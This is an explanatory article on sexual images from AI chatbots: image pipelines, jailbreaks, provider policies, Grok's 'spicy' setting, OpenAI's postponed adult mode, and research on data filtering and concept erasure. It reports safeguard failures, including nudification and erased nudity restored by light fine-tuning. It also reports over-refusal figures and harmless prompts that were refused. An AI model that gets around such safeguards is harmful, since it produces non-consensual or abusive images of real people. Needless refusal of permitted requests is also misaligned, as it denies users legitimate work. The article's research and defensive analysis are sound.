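# Sexual images from jailbroken chatbots, and the safeguards meant to prevent them

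## How a chatbot makes an image, and what counts as a jailbreak

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages, and the best-known ones now also make images. ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Gemini (from Google) and Grok (from Elon Musk's company xAI) can draw a scene from a description or alter an uploaded photograph. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). The company that runs a chatbot, called its provider, sets rules on what the images may show, and all three providers restrict sexual images in some way. Users have obtained such images anyway, including images of real people who never agreed to them.

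### From message to picture

A chatbot usually makes an image with two models: a chat model that handles the conversation and an image generator that draws the picture. OpenAI's developer documentation gives the example of a user who asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The chat model classes the message as a request for a picture and rewrites it. The one line becomes three sentences, which specify that the otter wears the scarf (the original left this open) and add that both animals look cute and the style is warm. The image generator works from this longer text and returns the picture as a long string of characters, which the app turns into an image on the screen.

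Checks sit at several points along this path. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists the company's own checks (a system card is a provider's public account of a model's risks and safeguards). A language model first compares the request with the company's policy, and a request that fails goes no further. A second model, which handles both text and pictures, then examines the input to the image generator and, later, the finished picture before the user sees it. A picture that fails this last check exists briefly on OpenAI's computers, but the user never receives it. When OpenAI measures how well these checks work together, it counts as failures only the forbidden pictures that would have reached the user.

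Grok works in much the same way. According to xAI's developer guide, *Image Generation Tool*, the chat model writes the text for the image generator, chooses the picture's proportions and returns the picture with a written reply. It can also call the generator several times in one request, for example to draw a picture and then edit it. Developers who already have an exact description can send it straight to the image generator, so a provider cannot rely on the chat model alone to refuse requests. In April 2026, OpenAI added a "thinking" mode that lets its system search the web and plan before it draws anything, according to the company's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026).

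### Editing a photograph

An edit starts with a picture and a written request. In xAI's example, the user attaches a picture and asks for it to look like a watercolour painting. The chat model selects an edit rather than a new image and sends the picture and the request to the image generator, which produces a new version. Pictures from earlier in the conversation stay available, so the user can then ask for a change to the watercolour.

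ChatGPT users can also mark part of a picture and describe what should change there. OpenAI's help page *Images in ChatGPT* warns that edits may extend beyond the selected area.

Misuse is harder to prevent when a chatbot edits a photograph than when it draws from a description, because a photograph and an instruction can each be harmless alone but harmful together. A photograph of a clothed woman at a bus stop breaks no rule, and a clothes shop might routinely ask for an outfit to be changed. Only the combination shows whether someone is attempting nudification, which means editing a photograph of a clothed person so that they appear undressed. OpenAI therefore checks the uploaded picture and the request both separately and together.

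### Diffusion and token-by-token generation

Diffusion models make images by removing noise. In training, a program mixes an existing picture *x* with random noise *ε* to get a noisy version, √*a*·*x* + √(1 − *a*)·*ε*, where *a* ranges from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). A neural network receives the noisy version, the noise level and a caption, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise the network estimates, often for dozens of steps. The caption influences every estimate, and each step changes the whole picture, so the broad layout tends to appear early and the detail late. Diffusion became the dominant way to turn text into images, in systems such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and Imagen (*Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models*, 2026).

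Token-by-token, or autoregressive, models generate a picture much as a chat model generates a sentence. A token is one unit of the model's material, which in text is a word or part of a word. For pictures, a common method is to divide the image into a grid and replace each patch with the number of the nearest entry in a learned list of visual patterns. The model estimates how likely each possible next token is, given the text and all the tokens so far, then picks one and repeats the process. The probability of the whole picture is the product of these estimates, *p*(*z*₁ | text) × *p*(*z*₂ | *z*₁, text) × … through the last patch. A decoder then turns the numbers into pixels. xAI used the autoregressive approach for Grok's Aurora model, announced in its *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024). OpenAI also used it for GPT-4o's image feature, which its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025)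 contrasts with DALL·E, a diffusion model.

Because a token model generates patches in a fixed order, it cannot adjust an early patch to suit a later one. This makes it difficult to change one small area and leave the rest alone, according to *Efficient Reinforcement for Visual-Textual Thinking with Discrete Diffusion Model* (2026). That might be one reason edits in ChatGPT extend beyond the intended area, though OpenAI's help page gives no cause.

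Many recent systems mix the two methods. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context* (2026), from Fudan University, the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Alibaba's Qwen team, presents a model that predicts image tokens, which a diffusion decoder then turns into the final picture. The newsletter Interconnects guessed that GPT-4o did something similar. Google discloses less about its method. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes an image model built on one of the company's Gemini chat models and counts the output in tokens, but these details do not establish how the model produces the pixels.

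The difference matters for safety mainly because it changes where a provider can intervene. Researchers developed many of the techniques for removing nudity from image generators on diffusion models, where a caption steers a separate drawing process, and they may not work on a model that reads and draws with the same network. Using a single network does make it easier to trace where forbidden content came from. Interconnects pointed out that this was much harder when one model rewrote the request and another drew it. But OpenAI's current documentation still describes a chat model rewriting the user's words for a separately named image model.

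### What a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is a request designed to make an AI system produce something its provider has tried to block. It counts as a jailbreak whether or not it succeeds, and whatever the user's motive. For example, OpenAI let outside testers develop jailbreaks against GPT-4o's image feature to find weaknesses before release. This kind of testing is called red-teaming.

A request that a product allows is not a jailbreak, however distasteful the result. What a product allows can also change. OpenAI tried to stop its DALL·E models from drawing any public figure, then in March 2025 let GPT-4o draw adult public figures, within limits on sexual, violent and hateful content. An elaborate attempt to get a plain portrait of a politician was a jailbreak against the older product, but the newer one would have drawn the portrait on request. This also raises the question of how much of the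 episode in which Grok undressed real people at scale required a jailbreak.

Sometimes a user asks for something forbidden in plain words and the checks miss it. The safeguard has failed, but the user did nothing to get around it, so calling this a jailbreak makes the safeguard sound stronger than it was. News reports often use the word both for these cases and for those where the user deliberately got around the safeguard.

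Using a stolen account differs from jailbreaking because it gets past the check on who is asking, not the checks on content. A person might sign in with someone else's password or send requests with a stolen key (the code that ties a developer's requests to a paying customer). The request may be ordinary, and it goes through the same content checks as any other. But the theft makes it harder for the provider to respond to misuse. OpenAI bans accounts that upload known sexual images of children, and asks developers to attach a stable identifier to each end user's requests, including later edits. With a stolen account, these measures can point to the wrong person. Someone can also combine a stolen account with a jailbreak, and a report of such a case has to distinguish the two because better passwords won't fix a weak image filter.

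Anyone can download other models, such as Stable Diffusion, and run them at home, where no provider checks the requests or the images. The model's makers may have trained it on filtered images or supplied a filter with it, but the user can retrain the model or delete the filter, and no one can suspend the user's account. Some models are available both through a chatbot and as downloads. Grok used Flux, from the German company Black Forest Labs, until Aurora replaced it, according to Tom's Guide's *Grok Aurora image generator is live*. xAI controlled Flux within Grok, but people could download other versions and run them without any company's control. A fake nude that circulates at a school could come from a chatbot or a downloaded model, and it is often impossible to tell which from the picture alone.

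### The kinds of sexual image

Sexual images of invented adults have no identifiable victim, but rules on nudity are hard to set because painting, medicine and sex education all use the naked body. Providers also differ on whether adults should be able to make erotic images at all. Stricter safeguards can block acceptable requests. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image feature on erotic content with examples from human testers, the full set of safeguards scored 0.884 on a measure of not refusing acceptable requests, where 1 would mean no wrongful refusals. The score was 0.912 without the chat model's own refusals.

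A non-consensual intimate image is a nude or sexual image, real or generated, of a real person who did not agree to it. The lack of consent makes it wrong, but a classifier (a model that scores how likely a text or image is to break a rule) can't determine consent from the image, though it can detect nudity and perhaps a famous face. Providers that forbid all nudity avoid having to judge consent, but they also refuse pictures that harm nobody. Better image generators make matters worse for victims, because an edit that preserves more of the original photograph also preserves more of the face. OpenAI acknowledges that the added realism of Images 2.5 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing sexual fakes.

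A check that looks for nudity will pass pictures of real people in swimwear or underwear, which are common in holiday snapshots and shop catalogues. But a man who has a chatbot put a colleague into a bikini has made a sexual picture of her without her agreement, even though the finished image might look like any beach photograph. The offence lies in altering the original picture, so a check on the finished image alone can easily miss it. Laws and company rules that define an intimate image by the body parts on view can miss it too.

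Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a minor, and in many countries the term includes generated imagery. Consent is irrelevant, and providers don't have to weigh a ban against artistic freedom. However, generated CSAM is hard to detect. Hash matching compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known material, so it can't identify a newly generated picture. An invented person has no date of birth, so a classifier has to judge age from appearance. OpenAI tuned its classifier for uploaded photographs to label doubtful cases as children, accepting that it would flag some young-looking adults. At GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI also refused all edits to realistic pictures of children. Testers who produce CSAM to find a weakness may commit a crime by doing so, a risk that is mostly absent with the other kinds of image.

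These categories overlap. A nudified photograph of a fourteen-year-old is both CSAM and a non-consensual intimate image. A picture of the same child in a swimsuit may be either or neither, depending on the pose and the country's laws.

### From separate tools to chatbots

In 2022, people generally made AI images with a dedicated tool, such as the DALL·E 2 website, or by installing Stable Diffusion. OpenAI added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023. The next year, it let users select part of a generated image and have ChatGPT change it. Tom's Guide's *You can now edit images in ChatGPT* describes using this feature to remove two stray moons from a picture of Earth. xAI added its Aurora image generator to Grok in December 2024 and announced that users would soon be able to edit their own images with it.

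OpenAI went further in March 2025 by building image generation into GPT-4o. It argued in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) that making images should be a primary ability of its language models. Google released its Gemini image model, Nano Banana, in August 2025, a more capable version in November, and another in February 2026, according to Raisinghani's *Nano Banana 2* (2026). OpenAI has since retired the DALL·E tool from ChatGPT, and its Images 2.6, released in November 2026, can also turn pictures into short animations.

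Chatbots brought photo editing to people who would never have looked for a specialist program or learned to use one. A user now needs only a photograph and a sentence, in an app already on their phone. With Grok, the photograph may also be easy to find, because xAI offers the chatbot inside X, the social network where people post pictures of themselves and each other.

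## What sexual images the companies' rules allow and forbid

OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft (which makes the chatbot Copilot) and Midjourney all forbid sexual images of children and of real people who have not consented. Their rules differ on erotic images of invented adults and on nudity in art and medicine. Midjourney is an image service rather than a general chatbot, but it is a useful comparison because its rules on nudity are the strictest of the five.

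### The rules in force

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid users to make non-consensual intimate content or to sexualise anyone under 18, but they contain no general ban on sexual images of adults. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, is stricter. It says the models should not produce erotica in text, sound or pictures unless the context, such as art, science or news, makes it appropriate. An adult who asks ChatGPT for an erotic picture of a fictional adult breaks no content rule, but ChatGPT should still decline. A user who then attempts a jailbreak does break the rules, because OpenAI separately forbids getting around its safeguards.

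The Model Spec also gives its rules different ranks. The ban on sexual content involving minors is a "root" rule, which has no exceptions for particular products. The rule against erotica is a "system" rule, which OpenAI can relax for its own products but users and developers cannot. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

Google forbids sexual content more broadly. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars users from making content for pornography or sexual gratification, and from making intimate images without consent. Its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* add that Gemini should not depict sexual acts graphically or show sexual body parts "in an explicit manner". Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work.

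xAI concentrates on real people. SpaceXSI (2026), the name under which xAI now publishes its rules, forbids users to undress real people, to place them in an intimate or sexual context, or to depict anyone's likeness pornographically. It also forbids sexualising children. The policy, in force since August, does not mention sexual images of invented adults.

Microsoft and Midjourney forbid adult content altogether. Microsoft's Copilot terms (2025) also forbid creating or editing pictures of other people without their permission, whether or not the result is sexual. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* require everything to be "safe for work", even pictures made in private and then deleted. They ban nudity, fetishes and people in showers. Midjourney threatens especially strict action against anyone who tries to make sexualised images of real people.

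| Provider | Invented adults | Real adults | Swimwear and underwear | Art and medicine | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No general ban for users, but models should not make erotica | No intimate images without consent | No specific rule | Exceptions for artistic, scientific, historical and news contexts | No sexual content, real or fictional |
| Google | No pornography or erotic content | No intimate images without consent | No specific rule | Possible exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work | No sexual content |
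| xAI (SpaceXSI) | No general ban | No undressing, no sexual or pornographic depiction | Limits on putting real people in revealing clothing, announced in January 2026 | No stated exception | No sexual content |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No adult content | No pictures of others without permission | No specific rule | No stated exception | No sexual content |
| Midjourney | No nudity or sexualised imagery | Same ban, with stricter penalties | No specific rule, but no sexualised imagery | No stated exception | No sexual content, real or generated |

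A company's filter can allow images that its written rules forbid, or block images that they permit. Midjourney warns users that a request may break its rules even if the software accepts it. Google admits that Gemini will sometimes produce pictures that its guidelines forbid.

### Why the edges are hard to write down

Midjourney bans nudity, so its rules forbid a life drawing of a nude model even if the pose isn't sexual. Google would probably allow the drawing as art, but its rule depends partly on whether someone made the picture for sexual gratification, and two people can want the same drawing for different reasons. A rule about what a picture shows is easier to apply than a rule about its purpose, but it doesn't distinguish nudes drawn for a figure-drawing class from pornography.

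A breast-cancer leaflet is a harder case still. It may need a close view of a bare breast, showing the changes in skin or nipple that a reader should look out for. Midjourney once listed "fixation on naked breasts" among its examples of adult content, which could describe such a leaflet. The current wording, which forbids nudity, sexual organs and "fixation on such things", is vaguer but no more permissive. Google and OpenAI allow exceptions for medical purposes, but a chatbot has little more than the user's word for what the purpose is. If the provider accepts every such claim, anyone can get around the rule by mentioning medicine, but if it demands proof, the nurse making the leaflet will probably use something else.

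The third case is a holiday photograph that someone edits to show less clothing. A woman may want to see herself in a swimsuit before she buys it, and a colleague may want the same edit of the same photograph, so the two requests differ only in whether she consents. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) required explicit consent before anyone edited a picture of a real person. Read literally, that would forbid brightening a group photograph until everyone in it had agreed. OpenAI now has a narrower rule on ordinary likenesses, which forbids realistic images made without consent if they could mislead people about what is authentic. OpenAI separately bans non-consensual intimate content, but does not define in that ban how little clothing makes a picture intimate.

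xAI tried to draw the line at the clothing. In January 2026 it announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes such as bikinis, a limit that applied to paying and non-paying users alike, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). This is simpler to enforce than a consent rule, but it also stops the woman who is shopping for herself. The limit had a geographical gap too. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes the worldwide limit on the X account from a second one, under which Grok would refuse to generate real people in bikinis only where such images were illegal.

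OpenAI's rule on reworking a user's own material applies more clearly to nudity. The Model Spec lets a model translate or reformat sensitive material that the user supplies, as long as the model adds nothing new that the rules disallow and does not fill in missing parts. Nudification breaks this rule because it adds a naked body that was not in the photograph.

Some companies set different rules for different degrees of sexual content. Adobe, which makes design software, separates nudity, implied sexual content and explicit sexual content in its rules for work that people store and publish with its services. Users may keep explicit material only in private storage, while nudity can appear behind a warning for mature content. This approach works for a company deciding who can see a finished file, but a chatbot provider has to decide whether to make the image at all, and a non-consensual image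 can do harm as soon as one person has it.

### The cost of blocking too much

The five companies publish little about how often they refuse acceptable requests for pictures. The best figure from a provider is still OpenAI's score for GPT-4o on erotic content, which implies that the full safeguards wrongly refused about 12% of acceptable requests. The testers were deliberately testing the limits of what was allowed, so the rate for ordinary users is probably much lower.

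Most other evidence about these products is anecdotal. After Microsoft moved its Bing image tool to DALL·E 3, users reported warnings for requests as mild as a cat in a cowboy hat and boots, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator Users Receive Content Warning For Harmless Prompts*. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, found that Bing had begun to refuse a request for a cartoon of an audience with tape over their mouths. The writer guessed that the filter treated the gags as a sign of non-consensual sex. These complaints show that the mistakes happen, but not how often, because people rarely post about requests that succeed.

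Other Bing users found that harmless requests for pictures of women failed. A Reddit user quoted by AIPressRoom suggested that the image generator had learned from so much pornography that it tended to draw women undressed. If so, the classifier that checks finished pictures might be working properly, and the fault would lie in the generator. Or the classifier may rate women's bodies as more sexual than men's.

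In a 2023 investigation for the Guardian, Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann ran hundreds of photographs through commercial image classifiers, including ones from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The photographs showed men and women in underwear, exercising or having medical examinations. The classifiers tended to rate the women as more sexually suggestive than men in comparable pictures. Microsoft's classifier labelled a picture of a clinical breast examination, from the US National Cancer Institute, as explicitly sexual with 82% confidence. When Mauro photographed himself without a shirt, the picture scored below 22% for "raciness", and the score rose to 97% when he put on a bra.

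At least some classifiers do have this bias, and it affects the kind of picture that a breast-cancer leaflet needs. But Mauro and Schellmann tested commercial products for moderating websites, before ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok could make images. Their results do not show how often today's chatbots refuse to draw a picture of a woman that they would draw of a man.

### Grok's "spicy" setting

xAI decided to sell some of what its rivals refused. In 2025 it gave Grok's image tool a "spicy" setting for sexually suggestive material, so choosing it was no jailbreak. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* connects the sexualised images that Grok later made of real women to a change in the company's philosophy, made in pursuit of more users.

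A reasonable argument for such a setting is that adults can ask openly for suggestive pictures of invented people, while the provider concentrates on protecting real ones. This depends on reliably telling the two apart, which Grok did not do. X rolled the setting back on its social network in January 2026 after an international outcry. The rules xAI published in August still don't mention sexual images of invented adults, so the company seems to have kept the principle and tightened the rules on real people. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) also counts AI-generated pictures of an identifiable person as intimate images, which the victim can ask the company to remove.

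### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI considered a similar change for ChatGPT, but not for its images. The company wrote in its Model Spec that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" since 2024, and that it was exploring ways to allow erotica while still strictly forbidding sexual deepfakes. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that verified adults would get erotica. According to The Decoder, he had not told his staff first.

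The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to launch erotic ChatGPT in December 2025, moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, and in late March postponed it with no new date. Engineers had trouble retraining models previously trained to avoid sex. When they used training data with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors thought the likely revenue too small to justify the risk to the company's reputation. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that the investors had also seen Grok generate illegal images of children.

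OpenAI's own wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed the plan when the company briefed them in January, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to find ways around the protections.

The adult mode that OpenAI prepared, which did not launch on time, never included explicit images. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a mode for written conversation only, which a company spokesperson called smut rather than pornography. OpenAI may have explored a wider range of content earlier, since the Model Spec's rule on erotica covers pictures and sound as well as text.

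Accounts differ on whether OpenAI has dropped its plan for an adult mode. The Next Web called it abandoned, while OpenAI said it was on hold indefinitely, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The company wanted to wait for long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that there was still no launch date and that the old limits remained. OpenAI's November usage policies do not mention an adult mode.

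### Freedom for adults against protection from misuse

Altman defended the plan by arguing that OpenAI is not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Adults in many countries can lawfully buy erotic novels and pictures, and a drawing cannot humiliate an invented person. When a few companies make billions of images a week, their taste also limits what many people can draw. A user on OpenAI's forum argued for blocking only illegal content, incitement to violence and whatever each user asks not to see. That list would still block CSAM and intimate images of real people, so this position is less extreme than its opponents sometimes suppose. Refusals also do not end the demand, which smaller companies with less public scrutiny already serve.

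The best argument against allowing sexual images of invented people is that a generator able to draw a convincing nude of an invented woman has most of the skill it needs to draw one of a real woman. The provider then has to recognise that a face belongs to a real person, which is harder when the person is not famous, and most victims are not. According to Axios, users could still make non-consensual sexualised images with Grok after xAI issued a safety patch.

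Dependence is a stronger objection to erotic conversation than to a single generated picture. OpenAI's advisers worried that people would form attachments to something that talks back, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The objection could also apply to pictures if a chatbot combined them with conversation. Qian, whom Fortune (2025) interviewed about relationships with chatbots, expected voice, text and pictures to be combined eventually.

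OpenAI estimates a user's age with a model, and adults whom it wrongly classifies as minors can confirm their age with a selfie, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* that the system took minors for adults about 12% of the time in internal tests. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10%, apparently for users of all ages. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, a 12% error rate would let about 12 million minors into an adult mode. OpenAI could set the model to classify more borderline users as minors, but then more adults would have to send a selfie to a verification company before they could read or see anything erotic, and many would rather not.

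Correctly identifying a teenager also helps only if the teenage version is safe. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested that version and found that its protections did not work as OpenAI had promised.

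## Keeping sexual content out of the image model itself

A provider that forbids sexual images can check requests and finished pictures, and it can also try to build an image generator that is bad at drawing such images. One way is to remove sexual pictures from the training data. The other is concept erasure, which changes an image generator so that it no longer draws a given kind of content. Researchers have tested both mainly on Stable Diffusion and other open diffusion models, because anyone can download and alter them. The companies behind the leading chatbots disclose little about what they do inside their own models.

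### Filtering the training data

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions, often billions of them. Checking them all by hand would cost too much, so developers usually run a classifier over the collection, drop the pairs that score above a chosen threshold for nudity, and train the model on the rest. Lowering the threshold removes more of the pornography, but also more paintings, beach photographs and medical pictures.

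The developers of GLIDE, an early image generator, removed every picture of a person from its training data, and the model could then not generate people at all, as Creţu, Kireev and colleagues recount in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025). Few customers would want an image generator with that limitation.

The developers of the first versions of Stable Diffusion, by contrast, left potentially inappropriate pictures in the training data. The model learned from LAION-5B, a public list of billions of web addresses for pictures, with captions. The list's makers had labelled such pictures but not removed them, so that each user could decide what to do. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, showed one consequence by asking the model for pictures of bodies from 50 countries, without mentioning nudity. On average,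 35% of the results showed nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. The training data had the same bias. Of the 100 pictures that best matched the Japanese version of the request, 90% showed explicit nudity, against an average of 22% across the 50 countries.

For Stable Diffusion 2, the developers left pictures with a high score for sexual content out of the training data. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested both generations of the model with requests likely to produce sexual images. Version 1.4 produced an unsafe picture 73% of the time, and version 2.1 still did so 49% of the time. The filter may not explain the whole drop, since the second generation also uses a different component to read the request.

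### Why children and adult sexual content should be kept apart

LAION-5B's makers had tried to remove CSAM by matching hashes and searching captions for keywords, but in 2023 researchers at Stanford University found that some remained. LAION later released a cleaned version, but removing image links from the dataset did not change models already trained on the old version. These included widely used models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, according to Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*.

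Removing all CSAM would still not be enough, because image generators can combine things that appear only separately in their training data, such as an astronaut and a horse. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit, therefore recommend removing children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow their recommendations.

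A developer could remove the adult content instead, but "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define than "a person under 18". Creţu and colleagues therefore tested removing pictures of children. They tried more than 20 ways of finding them in captioned pictures. The best method found 93.9% of the pictures that showed a child, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of those that did not. Roughly 7% of the pictures in one of the smaller datasets they used showed a child. If the share is the same among the 2.3 billion English-captioned pictures in LAION-5B, this method would miss about 10 million pictures of children.

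They then trained versions of Stable Diffusion from scratch, with and without the filter. Because making CSAM for a test is illegal, they measured how easily each model could draw a child wearing glasses, and human raters judged the pictures. The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success, which means that at least about 22% of single attempts succeeded. However, the raters thought the children in these pictures looked seven or eight years older than those from the unfiltered models, so the filter did make the models worse at drawing young children.

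Glasses are an imperfect stand-in for sexual content. Some of the images that the filter missed may have shown a child in glasses, whereas a dataset free of CSAM has no examples of children combined with sexual content. This could make the filter look weaker than it is. However, commercial models learn from much larger datasets, in which a filter with the same error rate would miss far more images of children.

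### How concept erasure works

Concept erasure starts from a finished model, which saves the developer the cost of training a new one. Many methods rely on guidance, the technique that makes a diffusion model follow a request closely. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the unfinished picture twice: once without any text (*u*) and once with the user's request (*p*). The program then exaggerates the difference:

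guided estimate = *u* + *s*(*p* − *u*)

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives 7.5 as the typical guidance scale *s*. Each estimate is a long list of numbers describing the noise across the picture. If *u* is 0.20 and *p* is 0.30 for one of these numbers, the guided estimate is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.95.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, used guidance in reverse to train a model away from a concept. In their method, Erased Stable Diffusion, an unchanged copy of the original model estimates the noise without text (*u*) and with the name of the unwanted concept (*n*). A second copy receives the same name and learns to give a different answer:

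target = *u* − *λ*(*n* − *u*)

Here *λ* sets the strength of the erasure, and training reduces the squared difference between the second copy's estimate and the target. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) still train with a target of this form in *Erased but Recoverable*.

If *u* is 0.20, *n* is 0.60 and *λ* is 1, the target is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. In the original model, a request for nudity gives a guided estimate of 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.40 = 3.20. If training succeeds and the estimate without text stays the same, the request instead gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (−0.40) = −2.80, which pushes the picture away from nudity as strongly as the original model pushed towards it.

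Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the model unchanged and adds a correction while it draws:

guided estimate = *u* + *s*(*p* − *u* − *γ*), where *γ* = *μ*(*n* − *u*)

This time *n* is the estimate for a written list of unwanted subjects, which includes nudity. The multiplier *μ* limits the correction to the numbers where the request seems to lead towards those subjects. It is 0 wherever *p* − *n* reaches a small threshold. Elsewhere it is the size of the gap between *p* and *n*, multiplied by a large constant and capped at 1. (The formula printed in the paper has "max" where the description of a cap calls for "min".)

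With *u* = 0.20, *p* = 0.30 and *n* = 0.60, the gap *p* − *n* is −0.30, which is below the threshold of 0.01. Multiplying the size of the gap by a constant of 1,000 gives 300, which is capped at 1, so *μ* is 1 and *γ* is 0.40. The guided estimate is then 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.20 − 0.40) = −2.05, compared with 0.95 without the correction. If *n* were 0.10, *μ* would be 0 and the estimate would stay at 0.95. The program can wait a few steps before it starts correcting, which preserves the image's layout and changes only the details.

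Anyone who runs Safe Latent Diffusion on their own computer can leave out the extra term. Erased Stable Diffusion changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so users have no separate part to remove. Gandikota and colleagues therefore wrote in 2023 that users could not circumvent the erasure even if they had the weights.

### How well the defences work

PromptSafe, a 2025 method, places a learned set of numbers, called a "soft prompt", in front of each request instead of changing the model's weights. Jing and colleagues first had a language model rewrite 572 harmful requests as safe ones with a similar meaning. They then trained the soft prompt to move the image model's noise estimate towards the one for the safe version and away from the one for the harmful version. A small network scores how harmful each request seems and adjusts the strength of the soft prompt accordingly,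 so harmless requests are barely affected.

PromptSafe was compared with other defences on requests for sexual, violent, political and disturbing pictures, and an automated classifier judged the results. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was one of the defences compared, and all the others protect Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Defence | What it changes | Unsafe pictures, sexual requests | Unsafe pictures, average of four categories |
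|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | Nothing | 72.64% | 38.19% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | The training data | 48.76% | 34.33% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong setting | Each drawing step | 56.22% | 26.12% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum setting | Each drawing step | 44.78% | 22.02% |
| SafeGen | The weights | 2.49% | 13.44% |
| Unified Concept Editing | The weights | 13.93% | 11.07% |
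| SafeGuider | Requests that look unsafe | 11.44% | 8.33% |
| PromptGuard | Adds a soft prompt of fixed strength | 1.99% | 6.22% |
| PromptSafe | Adds a soft prompt of varying strength | 1.99% | 2.36% |

PromptSafe had the lowest average, but on sexual requests it only tied with PromptGuard. The top methods also differed very little. The percentages for sexual requests are all consistent with a test of 201 pictures, in which PromptSafe would have let through four and SafeGen five. PromptSafe's developers also ran these tests themselves. SafeGuider likewise did better in the tests that Qi and colleagues ran, where no type of attack succeeded more than 5.48% of the time.

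The absolute rates depend heavily on what the classifier counts as nudity. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet, a detector many of these studies use, often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures, and replaces it with a model that looks for recognisable explicit nudity. Li and colleagues used NudeNet and counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies as failures along with genitals, so a picture of a barefoot woman in a summer dress could count as a failed erasure. Their figures are useful for comparing methods under the same conditions, but they probably overstate how much pornography gets through.

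There is less evidence on other kinds of model. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) tested ways to remove nudity from an open video generator. The paper's method left nudity in 11.1% of the results, while two methods that do not retrain the model left it in about half. *SACE* (2026) applied erasure to Infinity, an autoregressive image model. Infinity's approach is closer to the one behind GPT-4o's image feature and Grok's Aurora, but success on Infinity does not show that the technique would work on either.

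### Whether the content is really gone

An image model may still contain what it learned about nudity after that concept has been "erased". *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between methods that steer the model away from a concept and methods that destroy the model's ability to draw it. Both can look successful if a tester only asks the model for a picture of the concept.

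Li and colleagues found good evidence that the ability to draw nudity often survives erasure. They took models with nudity erased and trained them further on four photographs of a dog, as a pet owner might do to get pictures of their own animal. Co-Erasing, one of the erasure methods, had cut the nudity rate to 2% on ordinary requests and 12% on requests designed to defeat the erasure. After the training on the dog, the rates were 30% and 77%. Four pictures of a dog cannot teach a model to draw naked people, so it must have kept most of that ability. The broad definition of nudity does not explain the rise, because it applied both before and after the training.

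In the same tests, Erased Stable Diffusion failed on 44% of ordinary requests and 76% of adversarial ones even before the dog photographs, which raised the rates to 50% and 91%. These results are hard to reconcile with the 2023 claim that users could not get around the erasure.

The team's method is designed to make erasure last. A diffusion model contains many attention heads, small units that help relate the words of the request to parts of the picture. Some heads hardly change when a user trains the model on something new, and in an erased model their behaviour tends to return towards the original. The method finds the 30 most stable heads, locks them during erasure and makes the changes elsewhere. After training on the dog photographs, the model's failure rate rose from 2% to 6% on ordinary requests and from 14% to 26% on adversarial ones. The older methods did clearly worse.

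### What it costs in image quality

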